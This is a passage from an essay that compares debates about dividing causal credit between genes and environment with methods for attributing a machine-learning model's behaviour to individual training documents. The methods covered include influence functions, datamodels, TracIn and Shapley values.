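Bourrat regards this dependence as a real but familiar limit on heritability. Woodward described two ways a causal relationship can fail to generalize. It has low invariance if it holds for only some values of the cause, as when ultraviolet light raises the risk steadily up to some dose and differently beyond it. It has low stability if it changes with background conditions, such as diet or the use of sunscreen. Low stability in the relation between genotype and trait is what geneticists call gene-environment interaction. Woodward holds that unstable relationships explain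 less than stable ones but are still causal. Bourrat argues that if we refused to call heritability causal because it varies between populations, we would also have to reject most causal claims in biology and the social sciences. Sesardic likewise accepts that heritability is tied to a population but doesn't consider this a fatal objection.

The parity argument refutes the claim that heritability has nothing to do with causes, but it is a weaker defense of heritability as a way of reporting them. A drug trial also describes one population, but it reports the size of an effect, such as a 10-point fall in blood pressure, which a doctor can compare with the result of another trial. Heritability is a ratio and doesn't give the size of an effect. Bourrat notes that heritability is 1 whenever genes contribute any variance, however little, and environment contributes none.

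### Whether red hair can lower reading scores

The causal reading faces a harder problem when genes affect people's environments, as in Lewontin's example of skin colour and hiring. The sociologist Christopher Jencks and colleagues imagined a nation that refuses to send red-haired children to school. If the schooled children score 100 in reading, the others score 60, and nothing else affects the scores, then genes for red hair account for all of the variance, and the heritability of reading scores is 100 per cent. Many philosophers concluded from cases like this that heritability is useless for finding causes.

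Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, compare it with a case that people tend to judge differently. Some children have a gene that makes them love the musty smell of books, so they surround themselves with books, read more than other children and do better on IQ tests. Several geneticists have been willing to count the resulting IQ differences as genetic, reasoning that children naturally seek out surroundings that suit them. Yet in both cases, genes cause a difference in the environment, which in turn causes a difference in the trait.

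Sesardic proposed to settle such cases by common sense. Lynch and Bourrat object that common sense varies between people and over time, and offer a rule instead. They split the covariance between genes and environment into a part that starts in the genes of the people under study and a part that starts in their environment, and add only the part that starts in the genes to the genetic variance:

H² = (V_G + 2Cov(G,E)_G) / V_T

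V_T is the total variance of the trait, and the subscript G marks the part of the covariance with a genetic origin. Under this rule, the book lovers' extra IQ points and the red-haired children's lost reading scores both count as heritable. If clever parents fill the house with books, the effect on their children counts as environmental, because it starts with the parents' genes and not the children's.

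The rule is consistent, and Lynch and Bourrat accept its awkward result. They think it sounds wrong only because people take "heritable" to mean unchangeable, or to mean that nobody is to blame. They consider counting an effect as genetic only when no change of environment could prevent it, and reject this because no accepted definition of a gene includes such a condition. But as with Lewontin's inborn errors of metabolism, a heritability of 100 per cent is no guide to policy, since opening the schools to everyone would remove the whole gap.

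### The twin in the same environment

The 2026 paper *Heritability* replaces the usual share of variance with a comparison between a person and a hypothetical twin. Write Y(g) for the height that somebody would have with genotype g, everything else about their life being the same. Draw a genotype G at random from the population, and then a second genotype G′ independently. Counterfactual heritability is

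ξ = Var(Y(G) − Y(G′)) / 2Var(Y(G)).

The numerator is the variance of the trait difference between two "non-identical twins" with exactly the same environment. The denominator has a factor of 2 because the difference between two uncorrelated quantities with the same variance has twice that variance. ξ is 0 if changing the genotype never changes the trait, and 1 if the twins are no more alike than two strangers.

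When genes and environments don't interact, ξ equals broad heritability. The measures diverge when they do. Take the trait

Y = βgE₂ + E₁,

where g is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and E₁ and E₂ are independent environmental factors with mean 0 and variance 1/4. People with g = 1 respond to E₂ and people with g = 0 don't. Because E₂ is as often harmful as helpful, the two groups have the same average, and ordinary heritability, broad or narrow, is exactly 0. But replacing one genotype with the other changes the trait by βE₂. The variance of the gap between the twins is β²/8 and the variance of the trait is (β² + 2)/8, so

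ξ = β² / (4 + 2β²).

This is 1/6, or 17 per cent, if β is 1, and 33 per cent if β is 2. A geneticist who relied on ordinary heritability would report that genes make no difference to this trait, although they determine whether E₂ affects a person.

The gap between the measures can be wide for traits that people either have or lack. In one of the paper's examples, the effects of two genes and an environmental factor add up, and a person has the trait if the total exceeds a threshold. Narrow heritability is 14 per cent, broad heritability 30 per cent and counterfactual heritability 85 per cent.

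These figures measure how much difference a cause makes, but they aren't shares, because applying the same definition to environmental factors counts the interaction twice. In the version of the grower's trial with interaction, strain accounted for 25 of the 45 units of variance, soil for 16 and interaction for 4. On the new measure, strain scores 29/45, or 64 per cent, and soil 20/45, or 44 per cent, which add up to 49/45, or 109 per cent. For Lewontin's crossing genotypes, with both genotypes and both environments equally common, each cause would score 100 per cent.

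The score also depends on the choice of twin. An additive trait in the paper's examples scores 67 per cent if the second genotype comes from anyone in the population, but 33 per cent if it comes from the same two parents, because siblings differ less than strangers do. In that simple setting, the usual twin-study estimate is exactly twice the within-family figure.

Nobody can observe the same person with two genotypes, so ξ usually can't be calculated. The paper instead derives bounds on it from data that researchers could collect. In the interaction example with β = 1, where the true value is 17 per cent, the bounds are 3 and 100 per cent if E₂ is not measured, and 17 and 83 per cent if it is.

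### Smoking, asbestos and an equal split

Courts have to divide responsibility for single events whether or not philosophers think it possible. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, offer a method. Their example is a worker who smoked, worked with asbestos and now has lung cancer. An earlier study found these rates of lung cancer:

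| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.51% |

The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened but for the cause. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer and nothing else distorts the comparison, then 3.84 of the 4.51 percentage points of risk would be absent without smoking, and 3.56 would be absent without asbestos. When someone exposed to both develops cancer, there is therefore an 85 per cent probability that smoking was necessary for it and a 79 per cent probability that asbestos was. These probabilities can't be shares, since they add up to 164 per cent.

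Luo and colleagues instead list the ways in which such a worker could have come to have cancer, and assign responsibility within each. The worker may be someone who gets cancer only with both exposures, or with either one, or only from smoking, or only from asbestos, or in any case. A cause that acted alone takes all the responsibility. If both exposures were active, each takes half. If the cancer would have come anyway, neither takes any. Averaging over these types, weighted by how probable each is for a worker who did get cancer, gives

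smoking: (4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) = 51.77 per cent

asbestos: (4.51 + 0.67 − 0.95 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) = 45.57 per cent

and leaves 2.66 per cent for the worker's background risk.

We can't tell from the four rates how common each type is, but the division of responsibility doesn't depend on it. Suppose we move one worker out of "only smoking" and one out of "only asbestos", and put one of them in "needs both" and the other in "either will do". The four rates stay the same. Responsibility is also divided as before, because each cause used to get all of one case and now gets half of two.

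The formula is also each exposure's Shapley value divided by the total risk.

This does not entirely overturn Lewontin's claim about individual events. An exposure has a zero point, as a training document does, but the division still depends on a convention. Under the method's assumptions, at least 3.01 of the 4.51 points, or two-thirds of the cancers among workers with both exposures, required both. The rates don't show how to divide those cases, and the method splits them equally on grounds of symmetry and fairness. The paper allows for other rules to suit a legal context, though under many such rules the data yield only a range of answers.

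Courts do not always divide responsibility among causes. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, a 2011 UK Supreme Court case about mesothelioma, asbestos exposure at work had raised the risk of the disease by only about 18 per cent above the background level. A common rule would have required the risk to double. The court still held the employer fully responsible because the exposure had materially increased the risk.

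### The case that genetic variance is mostly additive

This effort to handle interaction might be unnecessary if interactions hardly mattered in practice. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, argue that additive variance typically makes up more than half of all genetic variance, and often close to 100 per cent. "Additive" here describes how the effects of genes combine, including those of the two copies of one gene. The figures don't bear directly on interaction between genes and environments, which was Lewontin's main subject.

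Some of Hill and colleagues' evidence comes from twins. If gene effects add up, fraternal twins, who share about half their genetic variation, should be half as alike as identical twins. Interactions depend on particular combinations of genes, which identical twins always share and fraternal twins often don't, so they would make identical twins more than twice as alike. Hill and colleagues collected data on 86 traits from published studies of Australian twins, each with more than 100 pairs of each kind. On average, identical twins' correlation was about twice that of fraternal twins. A shared home has the opposite effect on the comparison, so an equally large effect of upbringing could mask a large interaction effect. Hill and colleagues think the two are unlikely to cancel so neatly across so many traits.

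The evidence from other species is similar. In fruit flies, for example, the additive part makes up about 80 per cent of the genetic variance in the number of bristles on the abdomen.

The theoretical part of their paper explains how this can happen even if genes interact strongly. Take two genes, one with variants B and b and the other with variants C and c. An organism scores 2 if it has two copies each of B and C, or two each of b and c. It scores 0 if it has two copies of B and two of c, or two of b and two of C, and 1 in every other case. B therefore helps in the company of C and harms in the company of c. The additive share of the genetic variance depends on how common B and C are:

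| Frequency of B and of C | Additive share of genetic variance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 40% | 14% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 10% | 88% |

If C is rare, almost every copy of B is in an organism without C, where it does the same harm each time, so a single score for B fits nearly everyone. Most variants in natural populations are either rare or nearly universal, and Hill and colleagues conclude that interaction between genes is unlikely to produce much interaction variance. In one exception among their models, many genes can each do the same job, so an organism is affected only if all of them fail, and the additive share falls towards zero as the number of genes grows. But they argue that such extreme models don't fit the observed resemblance between siblings.

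### What a small interaction term hides

Lewontin had warned that a small interaction term doesn't show that causes act additively. Douglas Wahlsten argues in *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (1990) that researchers often miss real interactions, because an analysis of variance has much less power to detect interactions than main effects.

In a balanced trial like the grower's, with two strains and two soils, the number of plants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the variance it explains. Strain explained 25 units of variance and interaction only 4, so the grower would need about six times as many plants to detect the interaction as for the strain effect, even though rich soil helped one strain three times as much as the other.

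Wahlsten also warns against rescaling the data until the interaction disappears. Suppose fertilizer doubles the height of every plant, from 10 to 20 cm in one strain and from 20 to 40 cm in another. On a logarithmic scale, the effects of strain and fertilizer are additive. But a grower who sells plants by the centimetre and has only one bag of fertilizer should still give it to the second strain, which gains 20 cm instead of 10.

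Huang and Mackay (2016), in *Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, go further and question what a large additive component means. The standard method first assigns as much of the variance as possible to the additive scores, and only the remainder to dominance and interaction. Any other component would have the same advantage if it were fitted first.

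A single gene is enough to show this. Suppose variants A and a are equally common and each copy of A adds one unit of height, so the gene is perfectly additive. A model that treats A as dominant, scoring people only by whether they have at least one copy, is wrong but still accounts for two-thirds of the genetic variance. Likewise, an additive model accounts for two-thirds of the variance from a dominant gene.

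Huang and Mackay repeated the exercise with simulated traits that depend on many genes. Additive, dominant and interactive descriptions nearly always captured more than 40 per cent of the genetic variance, whichever of the three had generated the data. They then used real measurements of human height. One description treated the rarer variant of every gene as recessive, and another paired genes at random and counted only their interactions. Both captured slightly more of the variance in height than the additive description did. A large additive component therefore doesn't prove that genes act additively, because the same reasoning applied to the other two descriptions would prove that they don't.

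This refutes an inference that many geneticists draw, but not the 2008 paper, which distinguishes how genes act from how variance divides. Both papers accept that interacting genes produce mostly additive variance. Additive scores are therefore useful to a cattle breeder, who wants to predict the next generation from the present one, but they are a poor guide to how genes work together. The same caution applies to a linear datamodel, which also fits one score per item before anything else can explain the variance.

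Yeast experiments come closer to the underlying gene action, because breeders can make crosses in which no variant is rare. *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation*, a 2015 study of the offspring of two strains, found that additive effects explained 43 per cent of the variance on average and interactions between pairs of genes 9 per cent. A further 10 per cent was repeatable but unexplained, and may include interactions among three or more genes. Half the offspring in such a cross carry each variant, so a pair like B and C would produce no additive variance. The 43 per cent is therefore good evidence that many effects keep their direction from one genetic background to another. It is weaker evidence that the effects stay the same size, because two-thirds of the variance in such a cross would still be additive if a trait came entirely from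 pairs of genes that work only together.

In *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, Cromie, Lo and colleagues (2026) crossed eight yeast strains and measured the growth of 9,344 descendants under ten conditions. All genetic differences together accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variance, but the additive part ranged from 38 to 76 per cent across conditions. For growth on galactose, a sugar, and in the presence of cadmium, a few genes divided the population into groups, and a different set of other genes affected growth in each group. An average effect for one of those other genes would not describe any of the groups well.

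Additive scores also transfer poorly between populations, because they fit by averaging each variant's effect over the genetic backgrounds in one population. In the example with B and C, B lowers the trait where c is common and raises it where C is common, and an additive score fits well in each place. Hill and colleagues themselves conclude that if the interactions are real, a variant's effect may differ widely between populations, and a significant effect in one may not replicate in another.

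## The case for crediting individual documents

Cattle breeders use additive scores even though genes interact, because the scores predict the next generation's traits well enough to be useful. The best case for crediting individual documents also rests on prediction. Researchers can give each document one score, add up the scores to predict how a model would behave if trained without some of the documents, then train that model and check. If the predictions are consistently accurate, for both single documents and groups, it would be strange to insist that documents have no measurable credit.

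### One slope per document

Training reduces a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, summed over all the training examples. Suppose each example's loss enters the sum with an importance of 1, and an importance of 0 means leaving the example out. The trained model's behaviour, f, then depends on the importances. The influence function of an example is the slope of f as its importance moves slightly away from 1. To predict what happens without a group of k examples, we follow each slope down to 0 and add up the results:

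f(without the group) ≈ f(with everything) − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k)

Suppose a tiny model learns the average of its training data, the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12. The average is 6. The slope for the number 12 is (12 − 6)/4 = 1.5, so the predicted average without it is 4.5, while the true average of 2, 4 and 6 is 4. The slope for the number 6 is zero, because it equals the average, so the predicted average without both 6 and 12 is also 4.5, while the true average is 3. Both predicted changes are in the right direction but too small. For an average, the predicted change from removing k of n examples is (n − k)/n of the true change. With a million examples, the error from removing one is negligible, but removing a quarter of them would still change the average by a third more than predicted.

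For a model with many weights, the classic formula for the slope is

s = ∇f · H⁻¹ · (−∇ℓ)

The last factor, −∇ℓ, is the push that the example gives to each weight. The Hessian, H, is a matrix that measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a push. ∇f measures how much the behaviour changes as the weights move. In the tiny model, the push from the number 12 is 6 and the resistance is 4, and dividing the push by the resistance gives 1.5.

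The formula assumes that training has reached the single best setting of the weights, which rarely happens with neural networks. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) found that approximations to the formula can still give useful information about neural networks, even though the theory does not hold for them.

Slopes add up because of the approximation, but the real effects of retraining need not, as Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) stress in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. Whether real effects add up therefore has to be tested, and Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, were early to test this on large groups. They used logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between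 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training examples. Most groups consisted of similar examples, to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible. They then retrained without each group. The summed slopes usually underestimated the effects, as in the tiny model, but ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

This needn't happen. The same paper includes artificial data on which the summed slopes have the opposite sign to a more accurate estimate. Heo and colleagues built groups of very similar examples and found that the correlation was strong on an easy image dataset but nearly zero on some harder problems.

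Even so, the 2019 scores could do some of what a credit system should do. In a separate case study, Koh and colleagues scored crowdworkers who had written sentences that agreed with, contradicted or were neutral towards a given sentence. Each worker's score was the sum of the slopes of their examples. The scores ranked workers by their actual effect on the model fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.86 across genres of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their score, so paying per example would have poorly reflected what their work did for the model.

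### Scores from random halves

A slope describes small changes near the full training set. A linear datamodel gets its scores from much larger changes. Ilyas and colleagues built theirs for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the 50,000 training images.
2. Train a network from scratch on that half.
3. Record the network's margin on a particular test image, which is how far it favours the correct class over the strongest wrong one.
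4. Repeat with new random halves until there are 300,000 networks.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from a list of 50,000 ones and zeros, showing which images were present.

The regression coefficients are the scores. The fit includes a penalty that sets small scores to exactly zero, since most training images probably don't matter to any one test image. The same networks work for every test image, so scoring the training images for another prediction takes another regression but no more training.

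Datamodels need not be linear, but the predictions of linear ones correlated at above 0.99 with the average outputs of networks trained on new random halves of the data. The scores also identified which training images a prediction depended on. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen by score, or 0.4 per cent of the total, was enough to make the network misclassify the image.

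Why should one score per example work at all? Saunshi and colleagues answer with harmonic analysis, which breaks a function into simple, uncorrelated pieces. Two documents are enough to show the method. Take the complementary pair that raises accuracy by 40 points together and by nothing apart, and include each in the training set with probability 1/2. The four equally likely gains are 0, 0, 0 and 40. Let x₁ be +1 if the first document is present and −1 if it is absent, and define x₂ in the same way. The gain is then exactly

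f = 10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ + 10x₁x₂

The first term is the mean. The other three are uncorrelated, so the variance is 10² + 10² + 10² = 300. Of this, 200 comes from the two documents separately and 100 from their interaction.

The first document's leave-one-out effect is 40 if the second is present and 0 if it isn't, an average of 20. This is twice its coefficient, because x₁ moves by 2 when the document joins. The best linear prediction also gives each document a score of 20. It predicts gains of −10 with neither document, 10 with either one alone, and 30 with both. Each prediction is wrong by 10, so the mean squared error is 100, which equals the variance from the interaction.

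Saunshi and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of documents and any probability p of including each one. They write the behaviour as a sum with one term for every possible group of documents. Each term is a coefficient times a product of indicators, one per document in the group, each standardized to have mean 0 and variance 1.

The first argument for crediting individual documents is that a document's best linear score equals its average leave-one-out effect. Both are c/√(p(1 − p)), where c is the coefficient of the document's own term. The terms it shares with other documents drop out because the other documents' indicators average to zero.

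The second concerns the error. Let B₁ be the sum of the squared coefficients of single documents, B₂ the same sum for pairs, B₃ for triples, and so on. All the terms are uncorrelated, so the best linear fit captures B₁ and leaves an average squared error of exactly B₂ + B₃ + …. The fraction of the variance that single scores capture is therefore

additive share = B₁ / (B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + …)

Geneticists define additive variance by the same least-squares fit, with gene variants in place of documents. B₁ corresponds to V_A, and the later terms correspond to the variance from interactions. However, Saunshi and colleagues average out the random seed, so the denominator of the additive share has no counterpart to environmental variance. The additive share therefore corresponds to the narrow-sense heritability a trait would have if the environment never varied.

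The complementary pair has an additive share of 200/300, or 67 per cent, the same as the fully dominant gene in Huang and Mackay's example. The same caution applies, because a pair of documents that work only together still looks mostly additive. The substitutes, either of which gives the full 40 points, have the same additive share and the same scores of 20, and differ only in the sign of the interaction. Scores also depend on the comparison set, so the complements would score 36 each if p were 0.9 instead of 0.5.

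### How nearly the effects add up

Fitting a datamodel takes a huge number of networks, so Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate the leftover error without one. They compare the behaviour of models trained on pairs of overlapping training sets. Let ρ measure the overlap, from 0 for two independent random sets to 1 for identical ones. The average product of the two behaviours is then

h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

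where B₀ is the square of the mean behaviour. Single-document effects grow in proportion to the overlap, and pair effects grow with its square, so the shape of the curve shows how much of each there is.

They tried this on CIFAR-10, with random sets of 5,000 images from a pool of 10,000, and trained 12,000 networks for each degree of overlap. For almost half of 1,000 test images, the normalized residual was below 0.1. It is tempting to read this as saying that single scores explain more than 90 per cent of the variance for those images. They may not, because the normalized residual is

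(B₂ + B₃ + …) / (B₀ + B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + …)

and the denominator includes the squared mean, B₀, which isn't variance. Suppose a test image has a mean margin of 10, and that single images and interactions each contribute 1 unit of variance. The normalized residual is 1/102, or about 1 per cent, but the additive share is only 50 per cent.

Saunshi and colleagues also found that the linear fit was best for test images the networks classified confidently, whether rightly or wrongly, and worse for borderline ones. A large B₀ in the denominator would produce this pattern by itself. The test is therefore weak evidence about the additive share, although the theorem behind it is sound.

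*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) provides better evidence. Its method calculates the slopes exactly by working backwards through every step of a neural network's training run. The starting weights and the order of the data are fixed, so only the data can change the result. To test the scores, Ilyas and Engstrom remove a random part of the training data, predict the new loss on a test item, retrain, and repeat with other random removals. They then calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses separately for each test item. A high average loss can't inflate this correlation, whereas a high mean can inflate the fit in the overlap test.

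With 1 per cent of the data removed, the average correlation was 0.96 for an image network trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the image network and did no better than chance on Gemma. The new predictions were also about the right size, as well as in the right order. If these were ordinary correlations, squaring them would imply that one score per training example accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variance that such removals cause.

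The predictions got worse as the removals grew to 20 per cent. Lewontin's complaint about tangents applies here too, but it matters less than it did in the dispute over IQ. A newspaper's articles may be a thousandth of the corpus, so removing them leaves a training set very close to the full one, and a slope can estimate what the model would lose. But the slopes can't be added up to explain the whole ability, because documents that can substitute for one another all have slopes near zero.

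The method has practical limits too. Crediting one test item takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The training must also be "smooth", meaning that a small change in the data doesn't change the slopes sharply. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first is often enough to make it smooth, but the data used in those steps get no score. Their language-model results come from fine-tuning, which starts from a model that already has most of its abilities.

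### Tracing few-shot ability to text

Training a large language model on thousands of random halves of its corpus would take far too much computation, so researchers who want to credit text for in-context learning have used shortcuts. Some trace induction heads to training samples, but Han, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, started from in-context learning itself. They used OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, and 2.5 million passages of its training text, about 3 per cent of the total. They calculated the gradient, the direction in which a text would push the model's weights, for each passage and for a set of few-shot prompts with correct answers. They then selected the passages whose gradients were most similar to that of the prompts, 400 at a time for up to five rounds.

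They then trained the finished model a little further on the selected passages (at most 2,000) and compared it with copies trained on the same number of random passages. The biggest gain was in recognizing spam text messages, where few-shot accuracy was 64.7 per cent after the selected text and 46.6 per cent after random text. Selected text beat random text by more than one standard deviation on four of the six tasks that guided the selection. Training on the selected text made little difference when the prompts contained no examples, which suggests that it improved learning from the prompt and not just knowledge of the task.

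Han and colleagues reported the best result from up to five rounds, which favours the selected text, so the smaller gains are less certain. But the gain on the spam task was 18 points, while random sets varied by only about 4.

The useful passages weren't about the same subjects as the tasks. They contained more rare words than random passages did, and distant context helped the model less in predicting their next words. Han and colleagues suggest that such difficult passages force a model to work out which parts of a long context matter, as it must in a few-shot prompt, but they acknowledge that these comparisons are correlational.

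This is good evidence that small amounts of text differ greatly in their effect on in-context learning. It is weaker evidence about where OPT's ability came from, because the experiment measures what a passage adds to a finished model. Han and colleagues note that other passages may have helped earlier in training without helping now. The experiment also takes a lot of computation, about a week on 32 graphics processors for each task.

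Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, damaged text instead of adding it. They define a parallel structure as two phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template. One of their examples is "mortality rates again in 2015" followed soon after by "Infant mortality in 2013". A few-shot prompt is an unusually regular parallel structure, since all its examples follow one template.

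To find these pairs automatically, they trained a small model for one step on the earlier phrases and checked whether it became better at predicting the end of the later one. If it did, the phrases probably shared a pattern. They then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text, using four model sizes from 117 million to 1.6 billion weights. They tested the models on nine few-shot tasks, including changing the tense of verbs and copying a sequence.

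| Tokens replaced at random | Average fall in few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant context, outside parallel structures | 17.5% |
| Parallel structures, except word-for-word repetitions | 37.9% |
| All parallel structures | 51.1% |

(The falls are relative to models that continued training on undamaged text, and accuracy here means the margin over random guessing.)

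When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the damaged models directly on the tasks, those that had lost parallel structures did about as well as those that had lost random tokens. So losing parallel structures affected the models' ability to learn from a prompt more than their ability to do the tasks.

In the third row of the table, accuracy on the copying task fell by 82 per cent even though Chen and colleagues left all the word-for-word repetitions in place. Text that contains no copying apparently helps a model learn to copy, so a search for documents that resemble the copying task would miss some of those that help.

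These falls measure how quickly misleading text erodes an ability, so they aren't shares of credit for building it. All four models could already learn from prompts before the experiment began, and Chen and colleagues replaced tokens with random ones instead of skipping them because the noise would make the models unlearn the ability. The original text's contribution to the ability may differ from 51 per cent. The experiment also credits a type of text rather than particular documents. Parallel structures occur throughout ordinary writing, and a document would earn a share only for the examples it contains.

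### Adding up updates

The scores in the first three parts of this argument, from slopes to datamodels, predict what would happen if a document were missing. Other scores describe what happened during the actual training run. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known of these, TracIn. A document's TracIn score is the sum of the changes in a test item's loss each time the model trains on that document.

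If the model trains on one document at a time, the total change in loss is exactly the sum of the changes at each step. Each of those changes belongs to one document, so no interaction term is left over. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents TracIn this way, as a split of the total change in loss among training samples.

In practice, developers train on batches of many examples at once because training on single examples would be far too slow, as the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes. The practical version of TracIn therefore estimates each change by multiplying the training example's gradient by the test item's gradient. It does this only at a few saved checkpoints, which Barez and colleagues warn can make the scores less accurate.

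Scores that add up exactly to the total seem to provide what Sober said was missing in Jane's case, a common unit like his height particles, which we could count by origin. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim this, and the comparison is an inference from how the scores work.

Crediting individual documents doesn't require their updates to be independent. Each update depends on the earlier ones, because the model's current weights determine how a document will change them. Similarly, we could count Sober's particles even if genes and environment interacted, as long as each particle stayed separate in the result.

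Under the simplest form of gradient descent, each of a model's final weights equals its starting value plus the sum of all its updates, and we could label each update with the document that caused it. Dividing credit for abilities is harder because a network's behaviour isn't a sum over its weights. The effect of one document's updates on an ability depends on the updates from other documents.

Suppose a model's error on a task starts at 8, and training on either of two documents halves whatever error remains. Training on A and then B takes the error from 8 to 4 to 2. A ledger that credits each document with the drop in error during its training step gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 2. In the opposite order, B would get 4 and A would get 2, although the final model would be the same. Leaving out either document would give a final error of 4 instead of 2.

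| | A (first) | B (second) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed updates | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A document's Shapley value is its credit in the ledger, averaged over the two possible training orders. The same holds for more documents, averaging over all their orders, if the model trains on each document once, one at a time, and the order doesn't affect the final result. A single run then produces one of the ledgers that the Shapley value averages.

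Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage that TracIn, unlike leave-one-out, can give duplicate documents different scores. This is useful for describing one training run, but it is a drawback for paying authors. The scores depend on the order of the documents, which usually comes from a random shuffle, so two people who wrote identical texts would get different amounts by chance.

Both kinds of score add up one term per training step, but Ilyas and Engstrom's method also carries the effect of each step through all the later ones. In the example, A's first step removes 4 units of error, but B would have removed 2 of those anyway, so A lowers the final error by only 2. Their method would give A and B 2 each, which matches the leave-one-out effects.

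The ledger also includes credit for progress that later training undoes. If a document lowers the error from 8 to 4 and later documents push it back up to 8, the ledger shows a gain of 4 for the first document and a combined loss of 4 for the others, though the finished model is no better at the task than when it started. Those 4 units exist only in the record of the training run, whereas we could still count Jane's height particles in her body when she stopped growing.

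## The case for modelling joint effects

Slopes, linear datamodels and records of updates all give each document a single number. Researchers can also measure interaction by training models on many different sets of documents and fitting a function that predicts the outcome of training on any set. If someone needs the credit divided, they can then divide it by a stated rule. Lewontin objected to using shares in place of a table of outcomes that nobody had. On this view, computing shares from a known table is fine as long as researchers report the table too.

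### Two documents, two cases

Complements and substitutes are the simplest test case. Suppose a model scores 1 if it has an ability and 0 otherwise, and only documents A and B affect the score.

| Training set | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither document | 0 | 0 |
| One document | 0 | 1 |
| Both documents | 1 | 1 |

The leave-one-out effects of documents A and B don't add up to their joint effect. Each effect is 1 if the documents are complements, for a total of 2, and 0 if they are substitutes.

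The Shapley value of each document is 1/2 whether the two are complements or substitutes. With complements, the model gains the ability when the second document is added to the training set, and with substitutes, when the first is added. Each document comes first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so in both cases it is credited with the ability in half of the orders.

For d documents, the share of document i is

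φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the outcome of training on the set S, |S| is the number of documents in S, and the sum runs over every S that excludes i. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

A fair division exists, but it doesn't show the causal structure, because A's share is 1/2 whether or not the model would lose the ability without A.

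### What Shapley's conditions settle

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the whole gain; two documents that add the same amount to every set get equal shares; a document that never adds anything gets nothing; and when an outcome is the sum of two others, a document's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two. The last condition is the hardest to defend as a matter of fairness. It is mainly useful because it lets us calculate credit for accuracy on a hundred test questions by averaging the credit for each.

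The shares still depend on what someone decides to count as one document. Suppose the ability requires both A and B, and B's author publishes B as two files, both of which the model needs. Each of the three files then gets 1/3, so A's author drops from 1/2 to 1/3. If A and B are substitutes, B's author can get the same result by posting a second copy. A scheme that paid authors by the Shapley value of each file would therefore reward splitting and copying.

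A document can affect the model and still get a share of zero. Suppose A and B teach contradictory conventions, and the model has the ability only if it trains on exactly one of them. Each document adds 1 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second, so both Shapley values are zero, even though adding or removing either document always changes the outcome. Lewontin's example of crossing genotypes has the same pattern.

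### One curve, several scores

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) show in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* that leave-one-out effects and Shapley values can both be calculated from one curve. Let g(t) be the average gain from adding a document when each of the other documents is independently present with probability t. The leave-one-out effect is g(1), and the Shapley value is the average of g(t) over t from 0 to 1. Suppose two documents, A and B, are together worth 1. If they are complements, g(t) = t, because A helps only if B is present. If they are substitutes, g(t) = 1 − t, because A helps only if B is absent. If they don't interact and each adds 1/2, the curve is flat at 1/2.

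| | Complements | Substitutes | No interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, g(t) | t | 1 − t | 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out effect: height at t = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value: height at t = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value: area under the curve | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

(The Banzhaf value, another score from game theory, gives every set of other documents equal weight. Its shares need not add up to the total when there are more than two documents.)

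The score from a linear datamodel is on the same curve, at t = p, where p is the probability of including each document. Much of the disagreement between scores therefore comes from measuring a document's effect against different sets of other documents. A developer deleting one document from an otherwise complete corpus should use the value at t = 1. Someone dividing money among all the authors has no particular reason to prefer that point and could reasonably use the average over the whole curve.

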